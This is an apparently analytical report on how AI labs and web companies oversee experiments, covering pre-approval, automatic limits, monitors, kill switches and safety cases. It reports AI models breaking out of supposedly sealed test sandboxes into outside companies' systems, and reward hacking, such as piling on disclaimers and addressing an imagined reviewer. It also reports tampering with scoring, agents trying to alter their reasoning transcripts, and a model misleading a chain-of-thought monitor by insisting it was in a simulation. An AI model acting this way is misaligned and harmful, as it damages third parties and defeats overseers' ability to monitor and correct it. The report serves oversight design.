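Reviewing experiments afterwards lets them start immediately, and for most of them this does no harm. Of the 141,006 runs in the first search, six led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. With so many runs and so few break-ins, it would be unreasonable to have a person approve each run.

But a reviewer would not have needed to check each run separately, because thousands of runs can share one set-up, and all four incidents happened in tests from a single supplier. Anyone who tried to load an ordinary web page from inside those tests would probably have found the open connection in minutes. Anthropic lists careful checks of internet access before the tests among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. Approval in advance would have taken little effort for this fault, provided that the approver tested the set-up and did not just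 read its description, which said there was no internet access.

Anthropic also lost some of the time it had saved by not checking in advance. Once it discovered the break-ins, it stopped every cybersecurity evaluation, including the harmless ones. It paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks, and some were still waiting for manual review at the end of August. A company that relies on reviewing experiments afterwards can expect few delays for months and then a long one that affects everybody.

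The approach worked well in a less dramatic case from February. While training Mythos Preview, staff noticed that the model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to pile on disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a snapshot from before the habits appeared, changed the environments and resumed, losing three days of training. As with the scoring error, nothing in the plan would have alarmed an approver, so the fix depended on people watching closely and being able to undo the result.

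Real behaviour is also valuable because tests designed in advance leave gaps. Anthropic's testing before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic admits it had never run a test that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no legitimate solution. It now has such a test, modelled on the incidents. In a re-creation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

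The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true of the re-creation. Anthropic is therefore cautious about how far the results apply to the real internet. Cutting off live access makes its evaluations safer, but it also makes it harder to learn how the models would behave on the real internet, because a sealed test can only imitate the conditions in which the original failures happened.

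### Where the approach fails

Damage can occur before a later review finds the problem, even when everything stays inside the company. To see what flawed training does to a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 real environments that models had exploited or could have exploited. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. Anthropic's publicly available models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. A training fault that goes unnoticed for weeks may therefore change the model as well as waste computing time.

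A second weakness is that someone has to decide to search and know what to look for. Anthropic had the evidence of the first three break-ins for up to three months, and searched for it because another company had just disclosed an incident. It found the fourth because it was preparing files for an outside investigator. Routine checks had found none of the four. The company has since extended its automated monitoring to most internal use of its agents, which should help with the kinds of failure it already knows about.

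Flagging more problems is not enough if reviewers dismiss the warnings. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to judge each one its tools flagged. In some cases the reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

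Anthropic has so many records that it has to rely on Claude to review Claude, which creates a further problem. A model from the same family may share the blind spots of the model it checks, or accept its reasoning too readily. There is some direct evidence for this concern. When Anthropic ran its new monitors on the break-ins, the ones that read a model's chain of thought after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor judged that no real harm was taking place because the model had repeatedly insisted it was in a simulation. The same monitors caught the other incidents, and the September search flagged the Mythos 5 transcript, possibly because it started from signs of internet access rather than the model's intentions.

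Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests a partial remedy. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident, such as the response of a system it had contacted, without anything that came before. The copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real than the original had been during its run. A model can apparently judge related models better if it sees what they did, and what resulted, before reading their explanation. A reviewer could therefore assess the record of actions and responses first, then read the reasoning, and refer any disagreement between the two assessments to a person.

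## Web companies: live experiments without prior approval, stopped by automatic limits

Like Anthropic, large web companies let staff start most experiments without asking permission. They run these experiments on the public, but a program monitors the results from the first seconds and can stop an experiment.

Web companies run far too many experiments for anyone to approve each one. Lopez Kaufman, Pitchforth and Vermeer (2017), in *Democratizing online controlled experiments at Booking.com*, describe a travel site where anyone could test an idea and more than a thousand experiments ran at once. Cosgrove, in *Case studies from a methodologist on an experimentation platform*, reports more than 100,000 experiments a year on Microsoft's platform.

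### How a live experiment starts, widens and stops

Most of these experiments are A/B tests. Software randomly assigns each user to the current version of a product (the control) or a new one (the treatment), then compares the two groups. A holiday or a network outage affects both groups alike, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the new version.

At Booking.com, developers release almost every change as an experiment, even bug fixes. Iskra and Vermeer (2019), in *How we use online controlled experiments at Booking.com to release new features*, explain that new experiments start switched off, so installing new code changes nothing for customers until the responsible team turns the experiment on. The team can turn it off again within seconds.

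The company can also limit how many people a bad idea reaches. *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) describes how Microsoft does this for Office. A new version goes first to a small "ring" of users, where an A/B test compares it with the old one. If the new version meets criteria set beforehand, everyone in that ring gets it and another test starts in the next ring.

| Ring | Users | Usual length of test | Smallest change the test can typically detect |
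|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and staff volunteers | Under 100 to several hundred | Up to a week | About 10% |
| Other employees | Hundreds to thousands | Up to a week | About 10% |
| Outside volunteers | Tens to hundreds of thousands | Two to four weeks | 1% to 3% |
| General public | Hundreds of thousands or more | Two to four weeks, or longer | About 0.5% |

In the early rings, teams mostly watch guardrail measures (figures that must not get worse, such as the crash rate). Microsoft's system alerts the team when one moves past a set limit, and teams can have it shut the rollout down automatically if the effect is "extremely harmful". Measured harm triggers this checkpoint, so unlike a compulsory stop after seven days, it delays a harmless experiment only if there is a false alarm.

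Booking.com at first decided against automatic stops. Lopez Kaufman and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the company could easily have built them but wanted staff to take full responsibility for their experiments. The company thought an experiment's owners should judge whether it did more harm than good, although anyone in the company could stop a clearly harmful one.

By 2019 the company had made an exception for severe failures. Its "circuit breaker" monitors every new feature for the first three minutes and aborts the release if errors rise sharply. It stopped one experiment within a second because 47% of the users who reached the new code were getting errors.

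The circuit breaker checks the results about four times a second, or some 720 times in three minutes. Each check is another chance for a random blip to look like a failure, so the system reacts only to very strong evidence. Even so, Iskra and Vermeer write that running it much longer would cause too many false alarms. At the time, it had wrongly stopped only one experiment. After three minutes, the team has to watch for problems itself. Airbnb runs its fastest monitoring only for the first 24 hours of an experiment, because an earlier system that tried to store every assignment of users to experiments could not handle the volume.

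### A new ranking algorithm at 1% of users

Suppose a shopping site with 10 million visitors a day wants to try a new algorithm for ranking search results. It shows the new ranking to 1% of visitors, or 100,000 a day, and compares them with a control group of the same size. The system stops the test if visitors who see the new ranking run into errors more often than the control group does, by more than chance would plausibly explain.

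Xia and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the number of users each group needs: n ≈ 16σ²/δ². Here δ is the size of the change, and σ is the standard deviation, which describes how much the measure varies between users. With that many users, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% chance of reporting one that isn't there. For an error rate that moves from p₁ to p₂, the rule becomes:

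n ≈ 8 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

If every visitor is new, the site can expect roughly these results:

| Error rate with the new ranking | Visitors needed in each group | Time needed | Extra visitors who get an error in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 10 | 9 seconds | 5 |
| 2% | 2,400 | 34 minutes | 24 |
| 1.1% | 166,000 | 40 hours | 170 |
| 1.01% | 15.9 million | 159 days | 1,600 |

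The formula squares the size of the change, so a fault one-tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many visitors to detect. The mildest fault in the table also harms the most people before anyone detects it. A company would not run this test for 159 days. It would stop after a couple of weeks, find nothing wrong and release the algorithm to everyone. About 1,000 extra visitors a day would then get errors.

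If each group held half of all visitors, the site would detect the mildest fault in about three days. The fault would still harm only about 1,600 people, because the test needs the same number of visitors either way. But starting with a smaller share limits the harm done in the time it takes to stop a test. If the 47% failure ran for half an hour before anyone switched it off, about 1,000 people would get an error at 1% exposure, and about 48,000 at 50%.

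Real tests are usually less sensitive than the table suggests. Many visitors return, so running a test for longer adds relatively few new people. In Microsoft's smallest ring, a 14-day test includes only about 20% more users than a seven-day one. An average may also barely change when a fault makes the site unusable for a few people. If the new ranking always fails for one visitor in 1,000, such as those who use a particular screen reader, the overall error rate rises only to about 1.1%, and the system takes 40 hours to detect the problem.

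Adding more visitors to a test doesn't help detect harm that appears after the test has ended. The new ranking might favour products with exaggerated descriptions. Sales would rise for two weeks with no change in the error rate, and then disappointed customers would leave over the following months. Companies measure whether users come back, but Xia and colleagues note that such a measure covers a fixed period, such as seven days, and that the test typically has to run at least twice that long.

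### What the limits catch in practice

Xia and colleagues checked the logs of several hundred Office rollouts from 2018. In the two employee rings, 35% of rollouts significantly moved a guardrail measure. Of those rollouts, 79% showed the movement within three days, and the rest first showed it in the seven-day results. In the two outside rings, about 30% still moved a guardrail measure, and most of these movements were smaller than 10%. The figures don't separate harm from improvement, but they suggest that the early rings miss many smaller effects.

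User feedback can't replace measuring what users do. When Microsoft tried a new default view in Word for Android, most of the volunteers who sent feedback said they liked it. Microsoft's measurements showed that people who edited documents used the app more, but the roughly 70% who only read them used it less. Microsoft redesigned the feature.

More recently, Rydberg (2026) writes in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point* that Spotify reverses 42% of its experiments after guardrail measures get worse. The post also advertises Spotify's experimentation software, which gives the company a reason to present the number as a success. The number may well be right, but it counts only the faults that the limits caught.

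Tracking more measures catches more kinds of fault but also produces more false alarms. Microsoft warns that narrow technical figures, such as the response time of one component, are not enough to show how a change affects users. A single experiment on its platform can produce hundreds or thousands of measures. If a change had no effect on 1,000 measures, about 50 would still cross the usual 5% threshold by chance, and someone would have to decide which to ignore.

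### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

Some experiments are objectionable even if no guardrail measure changes. The best-known case is a Facebook study, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014), published in the journal PNAS.

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 people. One group saw fewer posts containing positive words, and another saw fewer posts containing negative words. Control groups had a similar share of posts left out at random. Software then counted the emotional words in people's own posts.

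People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. The reverse happened in the group that saw fewer negative posts. The share of positive words in the first group fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations. By the rule of thumb above, detecting an effect that small takes about 40,000 people in each group (16/0.02²), which few researchers outside a large web company could recruit.

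The public objection was mostly about consent. Facebook had tried to influence users' moods without telling them, and the paper treated their acceptance of the site's general data policy as informed consent. Inder Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, published a statement of concern. He noted that the Common Rule, the American regulation on research with human subjects, did not rule out using the data, but wrote that Facebook's practices may have been "not fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent".

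The tiny average effect in Facebook's experiment is compatible with a larger effect on a few vulnerable people, whom the experiment could not have identified. Facebook's defenders can fairly call the outcry inconsistent, though this doesn't answer that objection. The company's ranking software already decided which posts people saw, and nobody had consented to that either. There would probably have been much less outcry if Facebook had made the same change for everyone without measuring the result.

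In October 2014 Facebook announced that research on particular groups of people, or on deeply personal subjects such as emotions, would need a more thorough internal review before it could begin. The review would involve a panel of senior researchers and staff from the engineering, legal, privacy and policy teams. Facebook had in effect introduced advance approval for a narrow class of experiments, which it chose by subject because its usual measures would not show the kind of harm involved.

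### Meta's automated risk reviews

Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, however, later planned to automate up to 90% of its product reviews, which cover new features and changes to algorithms, according to NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025), which drew on internal documents. Until recently, people did almost all of these reviews.

Under Meta's old process, risk assessors had to approve an update before it could reach billions of users. Now a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision", which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. People no longer review projects by default, but they do if a project raises new risks or the team asks for their opinion. Meta audits the automated decisions afterwards.

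Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, although the documents showed it was also considering automation in areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, called NPR's account a mischaracterisation. *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, published by the IAPP, the privacy profession's main association, quotes him as saying that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He says staff write down the rules they would have applied anyway, such as when a product must delete data, and software then applies them. Anything the rules don't cover goes to a person.

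Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company judges them partly on how fast they launch products. Krieger said earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy director, was more sympathetic to automation, which she thought could remove duplicated work, provided people checked it.

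*Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025), an analysis from the privacy group EPIC, argues that AI is the wrong tool because it reproduces patterns, so a system that learned from Meta's past reviews would copy the company's past tolerance for risk and miss new kinds of harm. If Sherman is right that people write the rules, the concern about copying is much weaker. The system would still miss new kinds of harm, because a rule written in advance covers only risks that someone has already thought of. Catching new harms therefore depends heavily on whether the questionnaire reliably picks out unusual projects, and the people who answer it want to launch.

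Meta went ahead with the change. In October 2025 it cut more than 100 jobs from its risk team, as The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) reports, and kept human review for "high or novel risk" products. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026), Meta's chief privacy officer for products, writes that AI now does a first pass in most cases and that experts double-check its work. The company conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year. Even 20,000 would mean about 80 every working day, so the wish to automate is understandable. But Protti gives no figures on how often the experts overturn the AI's decisions, and without them readers can't judge whether the system works.

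### Does outside approval prevent failures?

Critics of Meta's change assume that independent reviewers make products safer. The best-known evidence against this, at least for ordinary software, comes from DORA, a research programme now at Google Cloud that surveys people who build and run software.

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) surveyed almost 1,000 people about their organisations' practices and results. The researchers sorted respondents into four levels of performance based on how often they released software, how long a change took to go live, how quickly they recovered from an incident, and what share of changes caused a failure. People whose organisations required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest group. Those with a clear, well-understood approval process were 1.8 times as likely to be in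 the highest.

Two of the four measures are about speed, so a slow approval process pushes a team towards the lowest group even if it prevents accidents. DORA therefore also looked at failures separately, and found no evidence that formal approval went with fewer of them. *Accelerate*, a book by Forsgren, Humble and Kim based on earlier surveys from the same programme, likewise found no correlation between outside approval and the share of changes that failed, and concluded that outside approval was "worse than having no change approval process at all". DORA's explanation, which it says the survey data supported, is that slow approval encourages teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, which are more likely to go wrong.

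These correlations come from a single survey at one point in time and can't show what approval causes. Suppose 30% of one company's changes fail, so it adds an approval board, which cuts the rate to 15%. Another company has no board and has always had a rate of 15%. A survey taken afterwards would find the same failure rate at both, even though the board had halved the first company's rate.

DORA also recruited people through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so it probably reached mostly organisations that already knew its preferred methods, though it did check for effects of industry and company size. Respondents estimated their own failure rates, and the lowest range they could choose was 0% to 15%. The survey therefore cannot distinguish a team that fails once in a thousand changes from one that fails once in ten, nor can it distinguish a brief outage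 from a disaster. It is reasonable evidence that approval boards slow ordinary software development without an obvious gain in reliability, but very weak evidence about rare, severe failures, which are the main reason to consider pre-approval for AI experiments.

Some boards approve almost everything. sysdesign-wiki, an online reference on system design, quotes a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority of about a million changes at financial firms. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they considered, and at some firms the board rejected none in 2019. A low rejection rate might mean that teams prepare carefully because they expect scrutiny, but a board that never rejects anything needs other evidence that it is useful.

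DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends that a colleague review every change during development, with automatic tests to catch faults and extra scrutiny for high-risk changes. This is still pre-approval, because the colleague reviews the change before it goes in. DORA objects to approvers who are so far from the work that they may not understand it.

More recent DORA research is about what happens when AI speeds up coding. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises that year's finding as more output, "but often at the cost of stability". Google Cloud (2025) adds that without strong automatic testing and fast feedback, a larger volume of changes leads to instability. Baolin and Harvey, in *Balancing AI tensions*, report that engineers often spend the time AI saves them checking its work. These are again mostly survey results, but they suggest that working without outside approval depends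 on checks that keep pace with the work.

### Which AI experiments could work this way

The web companies' method works best when a metric quickly reveals harm, a team can undo the change in seconds, and few people are exposed before the team does so. Many AI experiments meet these conditions. For example, a trial of a new data mix on a small model in a sealed environment exposes nobody, and the team can delete the result. For most such trials, it is enough to stop automatically if the trial wastes too much computing or the model's test score falls too far.

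Automatic limits work less well for large training runs, because a fault may not change any metric the team is watching, or may make one look better. Anthropic's scoring error caused no crashes, and reward hacking would show up as an improvement in the training score, so a guardrail on that score would not catch it.

A large training run also usually has no control group. A web company can tell whether a drop in its metrics comes from a fault or a holiday because half the users in the test still have the old version. To make the same comparison, an AI developer would have to train the model twice, with and without the change, which is very expensive for its largest models.

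The hacking tests that led to break-ins lacked two of the conditions, because nobody could undo the damage and a small first exposure would have offered little protection. A pilot of a random 1% of the runs in Anthropic's first search would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the six that led to a break-in (1 − 0.99⁶), and if it had included one, a real company would already have been broken into.

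The harm in those tests was at least measurable, because a model on a supposedly sealed network had connected to public addresses. A limit that ended a run at its first outside connection would have worked much like Booking.com's circuit breaker, and might well have stopped the attacks before they reached anyone's data. The limit would have had to stay on for the whole run, which could last more than a day.

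Even the order of the rings may need to change. Microsoft starts with its own employees because they can tolerate and report crashes, and a faulty version of Word can't do much harm to the company. When an AI developer gives a new model to its staff first, that first ring could be the most dangerous one, because the model may be connected to private code and training systems that no customer can reach.

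## OpenAI's approvals before training, staff use and release

OpenAI also treats giving staff a new model as a dangerous step. Under a scheme it published in November 2026, a model must pass one safety review before employees use it for ordinary work and another before public release. The company is introducing approval for its most advanced training runs too. OpenAI and Microsoft had previously tried approval in advance, but in the best-known case Microsoft went ahead without approval.

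### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft, its biggest investor, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review AI systems before release. In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, on users of the Bing search engine in India without the board's approval or the users' knowledge. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation of April 2026, adds that OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test.

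In June 2024 a Microsoft spokesman told The New York Times that the tests in India had not used OpenAI's models. He then corrected himself, saying that Bing had mixed in some results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had approved this only afterwards. OpenAI's role is less clear. Windows Central reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell the company's board of directors about the test, but also that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations.

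Pre-approval only works if the approver controls something the experiment needs, such as the model, the computers or a password. Microsoft already had the model and the search engine, so the Deployment Safety Board depended on Microsoft choosing to ask for approval.

Approving the test afterwards did not fix this. Once a test has run, refusing approval can't protect the people who took part and leaves the company with an awkward breach to explain, so approving is much more comfortable for everyone. The record of a late approval also looks much like that of a proper one unless someone compares the dates.

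### The Hugging Face break-in and the two pauses

Most of OpenAI's current rules date from the months after the July 2026 hacking test in which its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Requiring approval before staff use or release would have made no difference, because the model was never going to reach either stage.

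On 4 July an internal service that the models had been misusing became unstable and stopped. OpenAI began handling the matter as a security incident the next day. Staff apparently noticed because the service failed, so an intrusion that caused no disruption might have lasted longer.

OpenAI did monitor some internal work at the time. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, explains that the monitoring had concentrated on frontier reinforcement learning and staff use of frontier models, which the company considered the riskiest activities. The break-in, the worst incident, came from a test, which OpenAI had considered less risky.

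Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then examined each workload before letting it resume, in effect a hurried form of pre-approval. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold while OpenAI used smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour. Many workloads involving Astra, an upcoming model with possibly dangerous hacking ability, were also waiting. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the front of that queue, which reduced the delay that a blanket stop usually causes to such work.

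OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

On 20 September, soon after the new system began, an agent working on a training task gained limited internet access through a misconfiguration and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later.

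| | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| What the model was doing | A test of hacking ability | A training task that involved searching |
| First sign of trouble | An internal service failed | An automatic monitor raised an alert |
| Human response | The next day | Three minutes after detection |
| What the model reached | Part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems | An outside chatbot |
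| What OpenAI then paused | Frontier work with code or internet tools, and some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days |

Detection was much faster than before, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to halt the work. If this was an alert of the most serious kind, the August rule called for a pause about two hours earlier.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added blocks at two independent layers of its network. The company had spent part of August hardening and attacking its own research environments, and a gap remained, so it had good reason to doubt its other assurances about containment until it had checked them again. That justified a disruptive pause even though the lapse seems to have done little damage.

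### Safety documentation before a training run

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI published its safety documentation guidelines for frontier reinforcement learning. Their three parts cover technical safeguards, operational practice and incident investigation. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for a Chinese financial news site, describes them in detail.

The technical part has to show that the training is unlikely to teach bad behaviour, that the model cannot get out of its environment, and that monitoring would detect a failure of either kind. To make the training safer, OpenAI wants AI agents to find and fix faulty environments, people to review the data, and staff to track whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour in response. In the invented software-repair experiment, such a check could have found the mistake in the scoring program.

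The guidelines require several layers of containment and continual attempts to break through them. The company must also keep transcripts from training, tests and staff use in a form that nobody can alter. This matters for later reviews because, according to GovAI's Sam Manning, agents in the Hugging Face case had tried to modify their reasoning transcripts. Monitors must catch nearly all misbehaviour of known types. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

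Under that last rule, a suspicious run stops if staff do not respond. Under the August arrangement, staff were expected to pause the run themselves, so it would have continued if they were asleep or busy. But the new rule would not have helped on 20 September, when a person responded to the alert within minutes and the work still ran for hours.

In the operational part, another team member checks the completed safety case for flaws in its argument, estimates the risk independently and sets out both in a dissent report. The training team must respond to the report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of the research department or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run.

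According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), OpenAI wants the senior managers responsible for a training run to also answer for its safety case and the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. OpenAI hopes this will make training teams take the work seriously. It also wants staff to be able to find every later use of a misaligned model, such as writing training data or scoring another model.

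For serious incidents, the guidelines call for experiments to identify the cause, such as repeating part of the training with one element removed. Employees can request the original transcripts and samples from the misaligned model. The company should warn affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings when the investigation ends. If investigators discover something that undermines a safety case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI should have a plan ready for immediately pausing every run that relies on that safety case.

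OpenAI was still putting these recommendations into practice when it published them, and expected to revise them. It calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star". Aviation and nuclear power have long used such cases, but OpenAI doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous for AI, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Developers can't test an ability before a model acquires it in training, whereas engineers can test a wing before anyone builds the whole aircraft.

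*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about deploying a system in a given context, but a model changes throughout training. If staff wrote a safety case on the first day and never revisited it, it would soon be out of date, so it matters that OpenAI wants documentation before a run continues as well as before it starts.

### Research, staff use and release

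The scheme of 18 November covers every stage of a model's path to public release. At each stage, OpenAI combines four kinds of protection: training the model to behave as intended, limiting what it can access, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. The balance between them changes from one stage to the next.

| Stage | What the model can reach, or who can use it | Evidence OpenAI wants | Main protection |
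|---|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without internet access | Safety documentation for frontier reinforcement learning | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | The internet, staff messages, source code and internal infrastructure | Tests of the model's behaviour and of how easily people can monitor it | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| Release | Individuals and organisations outside the company | Wider tests, automated attacks and, for the most capable models, outside testing | Alignment, automatic filters and investigation afterwards |

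During research, OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm, so it depends on containment. It runs frontier training without internet access and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts the security staff and stops the work automatically. If this rule had been in place on 20 September, the work would probably have stopped within 15 minutes instead of after two and a half hours.

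For other alarms, a person still has to decide whether to intervene. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced on 9 November, that can stop any research workload. The model's output ends within 35 seconds of the decision. The system works at the level of the servers that run the models, so researchers don't have to build a stop button into each program. The output also stops if Control Room itself fails.

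According to 日本時事新聞, the 35-second delay arises because the servers store the result of a permission check for a short time before checking again. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. Because the checks repeat, a research model needs continuing permission to run. The Deployment Safety Board had no comparable control. If Bing had needed such permission from a server that the board controlled, Microsoft could not have started its test without the board's approval.

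Thirty-five seconds is still quite long for a large group of agents. OpenAI has used 10,000 of them on one mathematical problem. A group that size does as much work in 35 seconds as one agent would in about 97 hours, and as much in two and a half hours as one agent would in 25,000 hours, or nearly three years. A fast halt is worth having, but in September it could have removed only the part of the delay that came after the decision to stop.

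OpenAI describes letting staff use a new model as a major change in risk, because the model can then affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products. Before staff start using the model, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get round safety restrictions. The company also replays records of past work in Codex, its coding tool, to see how the new model would behave. It then applies the same filters as in its public products to block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Employees who use Codex must generally also turn on a checker that judges risky actions and sends them back to the user.

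Staff use exposed faults in the model for long-running tasks mentioned at the beginning, and OpenAI restored limited access only after it had added monitoring of whole sessions and given users more control. Before release, the company also reviews the alerts from staff use to see whether the model's behaviour has changed.

The review between stages covers the model and the safeguards. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that advises on dangerous capabilities, may examine the decisions, and a committee of the board oversees them. If the evidence is insufficient, the company can stop training or withhold the release.

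### Deadlines for telling the public

OpenAI has also set deadlines for disclosing lapses. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, explain that any employee can flag a suspected case, which safety and alignment staff then place on one of three tracks:

| Track | Deadline for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
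| Larger investigation, usually a complex case involving outsiders | Longer, though OpenAI may issue an early notice |

Security and legal obligations can delay publication of the details. If staff disagree about whether to publish, the Safety Advisory Group decides, and an employee who thinks the decision is wrong can take it to senior leadership. OpenAI also says it looks for incidents itself rather than just waiting for reports.

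The deadlines are short, but they start only once somebody has noticed a lapse. OpenAI announced the procedure on 16 September 2026 together with six incidents. In the oldest, from October 2025, models uploaded files to public hosting services without asking the user, and the public did not hear of it for around eleven months. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the incidents partly reflected gaps in the company's controls, as well as unexpectedly fast progress in the models.

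The slowest track will also tend to contain the cases that outsiders most want to know about, such as a break-in at another company, which involves a third party almost by definition. OpenAI has good reason not to publish a security hole before the victim has fixed it, and the guidelines require it to warn the victim early. Still, the six-day deadline will probably apply mostly to simpler, less damaging incidents.

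### What staff can still do without approval

Most experiments at OpenAI still don't seem to need individual approval. The September guidelines apply to frontier reinforcement learning, so a researcher trying a new data mix on a small model does not have to write a safety case. The guidelines also don't cover the earlier phase in which a large model learns to predict text. This exclusion is probably reasonable while the model has no tools, since it can do little except produce text.

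Tests are a harder case than training runs, and the July break-in happened during a test. Such tests must now run in a contained, monitored environment, and some workloads had to pass individual security checks before they resumed in the summer. But the published rules do not require three senior leaders to approve each new hacking test. As with Anthropic's hacking tests, approving a shared environment once makes sense if someone checks it again when it changes.

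After a model has passed the review for staff use, employees can give it new jobs, such as reorganising a piece of the company's code, without asking anyone. If the checker in Codex flags an action as risky, it returns the action to the employee who assigned the job, who is also the person most eager to finish it. Monitoring may then catch a mistake, but only during or after the work.

The word "frontier" is also open to interpretation. A team may describe its run as a minor continuation of an approved one, sometimes correctly. Someone outside the team needs to make that judgement, because the team has the strongest interest in avoiding a review.

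### What reviewers can know before a run

Reviewers have some evidence for judging a training run before its result exists, because reinforcement learning starts from a model that can already read, write and use tools. They can look at tests of that model, at smaller runs with the same method, and at snapshots from earlier in the training. OpenAI took this approach in August, when it held back its largest run and trained on a smaller scale first.

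Such evidence is weakest on how the model will behave later. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) divides the company's methods into fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Reviewers can have results from the tests and provocations before a run, but only for existing models. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Monitoring shows what the model does in its actual tasks, but only once the run is under way.

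Reviewers can know much more about containment, because they can test whether a computer can reach the internet before the model is finished. Containment failed in this way in both July and September. Testing in advance won't find every weakness, though. OpenAI had its environments attacked as a test in August, and one still had an opening in September. I would expect a good reviewer to conclude that a safety case should never rely solely on the claim that the sandbox is sealed. It should also explain what happens if that claim is false, how quickly a monitor would notice, and who would stop the run.

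### Who can refuse, and whether the paperwork matters

Giving each senior reviewer a veto makes it easier to refuse approval than under OpenAI's older arrangement for dangerous capabilities, in which the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership can overrule them. It also gives OpenAI more chances to catch a serious flaw. If three reviewers work independently and each has a 50% chance of spotting the flaw, the chance that at least one does is 87.5% (1 − 0.5³), but it stays close to 50% if all three rely on the same misleading paragraph. The dissent report is therefore probably more useful than another signature, provided its author inspects the systems and doesn't just reread the document.

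Vetoes can also stop safe runs. If three reviewers each independently refuse 10% of safe runs, about 27% of those runs will fail to get approval at the first attempt (1 − 0.9³). That rate may be acceptable for a handful of very large runs a year, but it would be far too high if every small experiment needed the same approval.

All the reviewers with a veto work for OpenAI, and at least one may be responsible for the run in question. They also know that a refusal could cause OpenAI to lose ground to its competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises the company's own argument that this can happen to a developer that holds back alone. The two pauses show that OpenAI will sometimes accept that risk, but both followed an incident. Refusing a run is harder when nothing has gone wrong yet and the only evidence against the run is a gap in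 somebody's argument.

Critics of safety cases worry that people write them to justify a decision they have already made. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case but caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the main dangers, and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork.

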